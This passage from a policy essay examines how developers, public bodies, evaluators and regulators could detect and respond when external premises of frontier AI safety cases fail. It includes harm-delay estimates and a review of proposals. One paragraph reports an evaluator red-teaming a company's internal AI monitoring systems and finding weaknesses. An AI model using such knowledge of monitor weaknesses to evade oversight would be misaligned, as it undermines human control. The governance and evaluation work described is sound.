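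Relying on developers alone would also be risky because they may not look for new risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 5% for monitoring novel risks. The company monitored security but had no defined process for identifying new risks after release.

The public body could announce that the number of capable attackers had tripled, but each developer would have to work out what this meant for its own safety case. If several cases failed, the developers would need to respond at about the same time, or attackers would switch to whichever developer was slowest to respond.

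**Rivals' safeguards.** If a rival weakens its safeguards, its staff are likely to know first, but disclosing the change would hurt the rival. The developer that relies on those safeguards also has a stake, since a marginal-risk clause might let it loosen its own if the rival's are weaker. So neither company should be the only one to verify the change.

Outside testers can attack a rival's public model without the rival's help, but they need its permission to examine the safeguards on its internal systems. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A law that guarantees access would matter more for this premise than for the other two.

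The parties also differ in what they can do. The rival can restore its safeguards, and a regulator may be able to require it to, but the developer that relied on those safeguards can only compensate by strengthening its own.

### How long a failed premise could go without a response

Suppose a premise fails on day 0 and expected harm immediately rises to $120 million a year, as in the earlier worked example. The estimates below compare the formal routes by which a developer might respond. They rest on these assumptions:

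- A month has 30 days and a year has 360. The failure is equally likely to come at any point in a reporting cycle.
- Anyone who checks will find the change, but nobody acts on it before the formal process is complete.
- A Risk Report covers events up to 30 days before publication. The developer has judged their effect by the day it publishes.
- The EU provider has listed the right condition in its Model Report and checks it once a month. It then takes 70 days to reassess the model and 28 to approve the update, as in the earlier example. The AI Office receives the update a week later.
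- A public report covers evidence up to 60 days before publication. The developer reads it that day, then needs the same 98 days to reassess and approve.
- Strengthening the safeguards takes another 30 days, the response time in the 2025 misuse safety case.

| Route | Average time until the change surfaces | Longest time until it surfaces | Average time until safeguards change | Expected harm by then |
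|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Report every three months | 75 days | 120 days | 105 days | $35 million |
| Risk Report every six months | 120 days | 210 days | 150 days | $50 million |
| EU Model Report, condition listed | 120 days | 135 days | 143 days | $48 million |
| Yearly public report | 240 days | 420 days | 368 days | $123 million |
| Public report with updates every three months | 105 days | 150 days | 233 days | $78 million |

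With a Risk Report every six months, the developer would on average use up its yearly harm limit of $50 million before it changed anything. The EU route is hardly faster, even though the provider checks the premise every month, because most of the delay comes from the reassessment. Under the EU route, only the AI Office learns of the change, whereas other developers also learn of it from a Risk Report. The estimate holds only if the provider has listed the right condition, since otherwise it might have no fixed date by which it would notice the failure.

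These routes can run at the same time, and a developer could always act sooner on its own initiative. By these estimates, the EU provider would act about two weeks earlier if it checked the premise every day instead of every month. If it could judge the effect of one failed premise in 14 days instead of repeating the whole assessment over 98, it would act 12 weeks earlier, after 59 days on average. To judge it that quickly, the provider would need to know in advance which parts of its argument depended on the premise.

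### What the published proposals would do

Others have already proposed giving each job to whoever is best placed to do it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) gave developers primary responsibility for testing what their systems can do, and suggested that governments and other third parties were often better placed to assess effects on society. Later proposals cover safety cases in more detail, but most focus on changes to the model.

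*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a trial-like review of AI systems. The developer would submit a safety case, and outside experts would submit a "risk case" setting out how the system could fail. The two sides would ideally debate in person over several rounds before an evaluator decided. After approval, outside auditors would keep checking whether the safety case still held, and the regulator would revoke the developer's certificate immediately if new evidence invalidated it.

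Their main examples of such evidence are new jailbreaks and models that learn after release. The experts writing the risk case would also have good reason to bring up a new open-weight model. But if five developers relied on the same premise and it failed, immediate revocation would mean that all five lost their certificates on the same day, and a regulator might hesitate to take such a drastic step.

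Buhl and colleagues say a review body needs expertise, enough time, the power to demand information, and access to models. They suggest that provisional bodies only give advice at first and make decisions once they have more experience. They would also have developers update a safety case at regular intervals or after a trigger such as a new jailbreak. A case could have an expiry date, and they give two years as an example. That is too long for a claim about open-weight models, which have been up to about a year behind the best closed ones. Giving each premise its own expiry date would be better.

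*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes software tools for three groups. Developers would use a "builder" to write safety cases and update them with new test results. Government bodies or accredited third parties would use a "validator" to check that a case was complete and its evidence authentic. A "registry" would store approved cases so that oversight bodies could compare them and trace changes. If the registry recorded premises separately, it could quickly show which cases relied on a failed premise, but somebody else would have to discover the failure first.

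The Oxford-led paper *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) names the groups best placed to solve each problem it identifies. It leaves out monitoring and review to keep the paper manageable, so it does not assign the tasks discussed here. But it gives a good reason for developers to share their assumptions. Some developers measure risk against a rival's model and others against an earlier version of their own, and the paper warns that these shifting baselines can hide a rise in total risk.

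*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work continuously inside AI companies and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. If a company did not resolve a serious concern, the evaluators would take it to the board and eventually to the government. In a trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The proposal initially covers companies' internal use of AI, but the same access could help evaluators check whether a rival still had the safeguards it claimed.

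*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) focuses on who pays evaluators. It proposes that AI companies be required to pay into a common fund, with fees on a sliding scale, and that a separate administrator choose and pay the evaluators. An evaluator could report that there was not enough evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding information. Kalkar and colleagues work for organizations involved in AI evaluation, which might benefit from such a fund, but evaluators do have a conflict of interest when the companies they evaluate choose and pay them.

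Each proposal would handle the three premises differently:

| Proposal | New open-weight model | Attackers need less skill | Rival weakens its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues (2024) | Outside experts could raise it in a risk case | Auditors might notice it in the developer's records | An auditor at one company may not see it |
| Buhl and colleagues | Developer updates its case if it has listed this as a trigger | Same | Same, but the developer may not find out |
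| Lee and colleagues | Registry could identify affected cases | Registry could identify affected cases | Registry could compare safeguards if both companies took part |
| Thurnherr and colleagues | Assigns the writing of tests | Assigns tests of a model's help, but not the counting of attackers | Assigns the writing of attack tests |
| Ziosi and colleagues | Explains the need for a common comparison point | Criticizes thresholds that ignore outside threats | Warns against comparisons with competitors |
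| Charnock and colleagues | Evaluators could ask the company about it | Evaluators could see relevant company records | Evaluators inside the rival could verify it |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Fund could pay for a new test | Combined findings could show a trend | Fund could pay for a new test |

Much of the table describes what someone could do under a proposal, because few of the proposals make anyone responsible for noticing when outside conditions change.

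### A mixed design

A mixed design with four parts could fill this gap by combining the registry, the embedded evaluators and the common fund with a public list of premises.

A public body such as AISI or the AI Office would maintain a list of the premises that many safety cases share. Each entry would have a number, an estimate with a range, the date of the evidence, and an expiry date. For example, an entry might contain the estimate that the best open-weight model is five to nine months behind the best closed one at planning cyberattacks, with an expiry date three months away. The body would recheck each entry monthly, and sooner after an important event such as a major model release.

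Developers would register which entries they relied on and keep their own list of premises that only they used. They would still have to monitor outside conditions themselves and report evidence that contradicted the public estimate. A developer could use a more cautious figure without asking, but would have to justify a less cautious one.

Outside evaluators, paid from the common fund, would verify changes to the public entries. Evaluators working inside each company would also check that its register was complete. For example, they might find that a developer had assumed in its risk calculation that open-weight models were weak, but had not registered that premise.

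When an entry changed, the public body would notify every developer that relied on it. Each developer would have 30 days to show that its safety case still held or explain what it would change. The regulator could demand a better answer, require temporary safeguards, or restrict the model if the developer did not respond. Ideally the regulator would be separate from the public body, so that the people estimating the number of attackers would not also have to defend restricting a model.

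Under the assumptions used for the other routes, the monthly check would find the change after 15 days on average. If outside verification took 14 days, the developer's answer took 30 days and the new safeguards took another 30, the process would take 89 days. Expected harm in that time would be about $30 million, compared with $50 million with a six-monthly Risk Report.

That advantage depends on the 30-day deadline. If each developer instead repeated its full assessment over 98 days, the process would take 157 days, a week longer than the Risk Report route, because outside verification adds a step. The design is worthwhile only if developers can answer a narrow question quickly.

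The EU could probably try much of this under its existing rules, if the AI Office set a deadline for replies and standardized the conditions that signatories already list. In the United States, Congress or the states would have to create more of the system.

### Objections to dividing the work

**A warning could get lost between organizations.** The work passes from whoever detects a change to those who verify it, judge it and act on it. If each of these three handovers succeeds 90% of the time, a warning has a 73% chance of getting through. A single organization would have fewer handovers, though its departments can also fail to pass warnings on.

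Two rules would reduce the danger. The sender could remain responsible for a warning until the recipient accepted it in writing, so an unanswered email would not count as a handover. Security firms and researchers could send warnings directly to developers as well as to the public body. If the direct route had the same 73% chance of success and failed independently of the first, the chance that at least one warning got through would rise to 93%.

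**When many participants share the work, each could blame another.** Kalkar and colleagues list 15 kinds of participant in their proposed system, including insurers, courts, standards bodies and an arbitration authority. They argue that an evaluator's findings should be treated as evidence, not verdicts. That spares evaluators from making political decisions, but it could leave a developer waiting for the regulator while the regulator waits for more evidence.

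The developer alone should be responsible for the whole safety case, since it chose to release the model. An official estimate would help it make decisions but would not excuse it for ignoring contrary evidence or relying on an expired entry. The public body would be responsible for rechecking entries on time, and the regulator for acting on missing or inadequate replies. After a serious incident, an investigator could compare the dates on which each of them learned that the outside condition had changed and responded.

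**The cost could burden small developers most.** If monitoring one premise costs $3 million a year, as in the earlier example, that is 0.6% of a company's $500 million revenue but 15% of a $20 million revenue. Small developers could use common entries for free, and a sliding scale would reduce their contribution to the fund.

Many small companies also build products on another company's frontier model and cannot examine how it works. Barrett and colleagues recommend that frontier developers supply a safety case for the model as a component, stating the assumptions under which it holds and what it requires of customers. Before building a robot that works alone, for example, a robot maker could learn that the case assumes human oversight. If the developer also listed the numbers of the public entries it relied on, its customers would know when to ask for an update.

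Exempting small developers altogether would save them money but could miss an important source of change, because a small company can release an open-weight model that undermines everyone else's safety case. A public body could test such a model without requiring the company to prepare a full register.

**Some information is too dangerous or valuable to share.** A public entry, like a public report, could help attackers if it was too specific. A register could also show attackers which assumptions each company's safety depended on. A warning based on secret intelligence might give a developer too little information to judge its effect.

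The public body could publish general estimates and keep the dangerous details in a restricted version. The register would need to contain only the numbers of the entries a company relied on, while the company and its evaluators kept its exact safety margins to themselves. At each developer, a few employees with security clearance could receive the secret evidence and work out what it meant for the safety case. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar separation, in which the company and its overseer see the full findings, other parties see only what concerns them, and the public gets a short statement of the result and its limits.

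This would still make it harder for outsiders to check the public body's reasoning. A second group of cleared experts could partly remedy this by reviewing a sample of the secret entries each year and publishing how often they disagreed.

**Some developers are outside the regulator's reach.** A regulator in Europe or the United States may be unable to make a foreign company strengthen its safeguards, and other governments may not do so either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of the 136 provisions it examined used self-assessment, while 30 allowed for assessment by an independent third party. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

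Governments could begin by exchanging warnings, which requires less trust than enforcing each other's rules. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed to the World Internet Conference's report, which calls for joint incident reporting and safety tests with comparable results. The report does not commit the companies to anything, but it suggests some common ground.

If a foreign developer will not cooperate, the public body can still test that developer's open-weight models and warn domestic developers, who can then check whether their own models add to the danger. But restricting domestic models will not remove the foreign ones, so software makers may also have to fix flaws faster, and companies that sell dangerous biological materials may have to check their customers more carefully.
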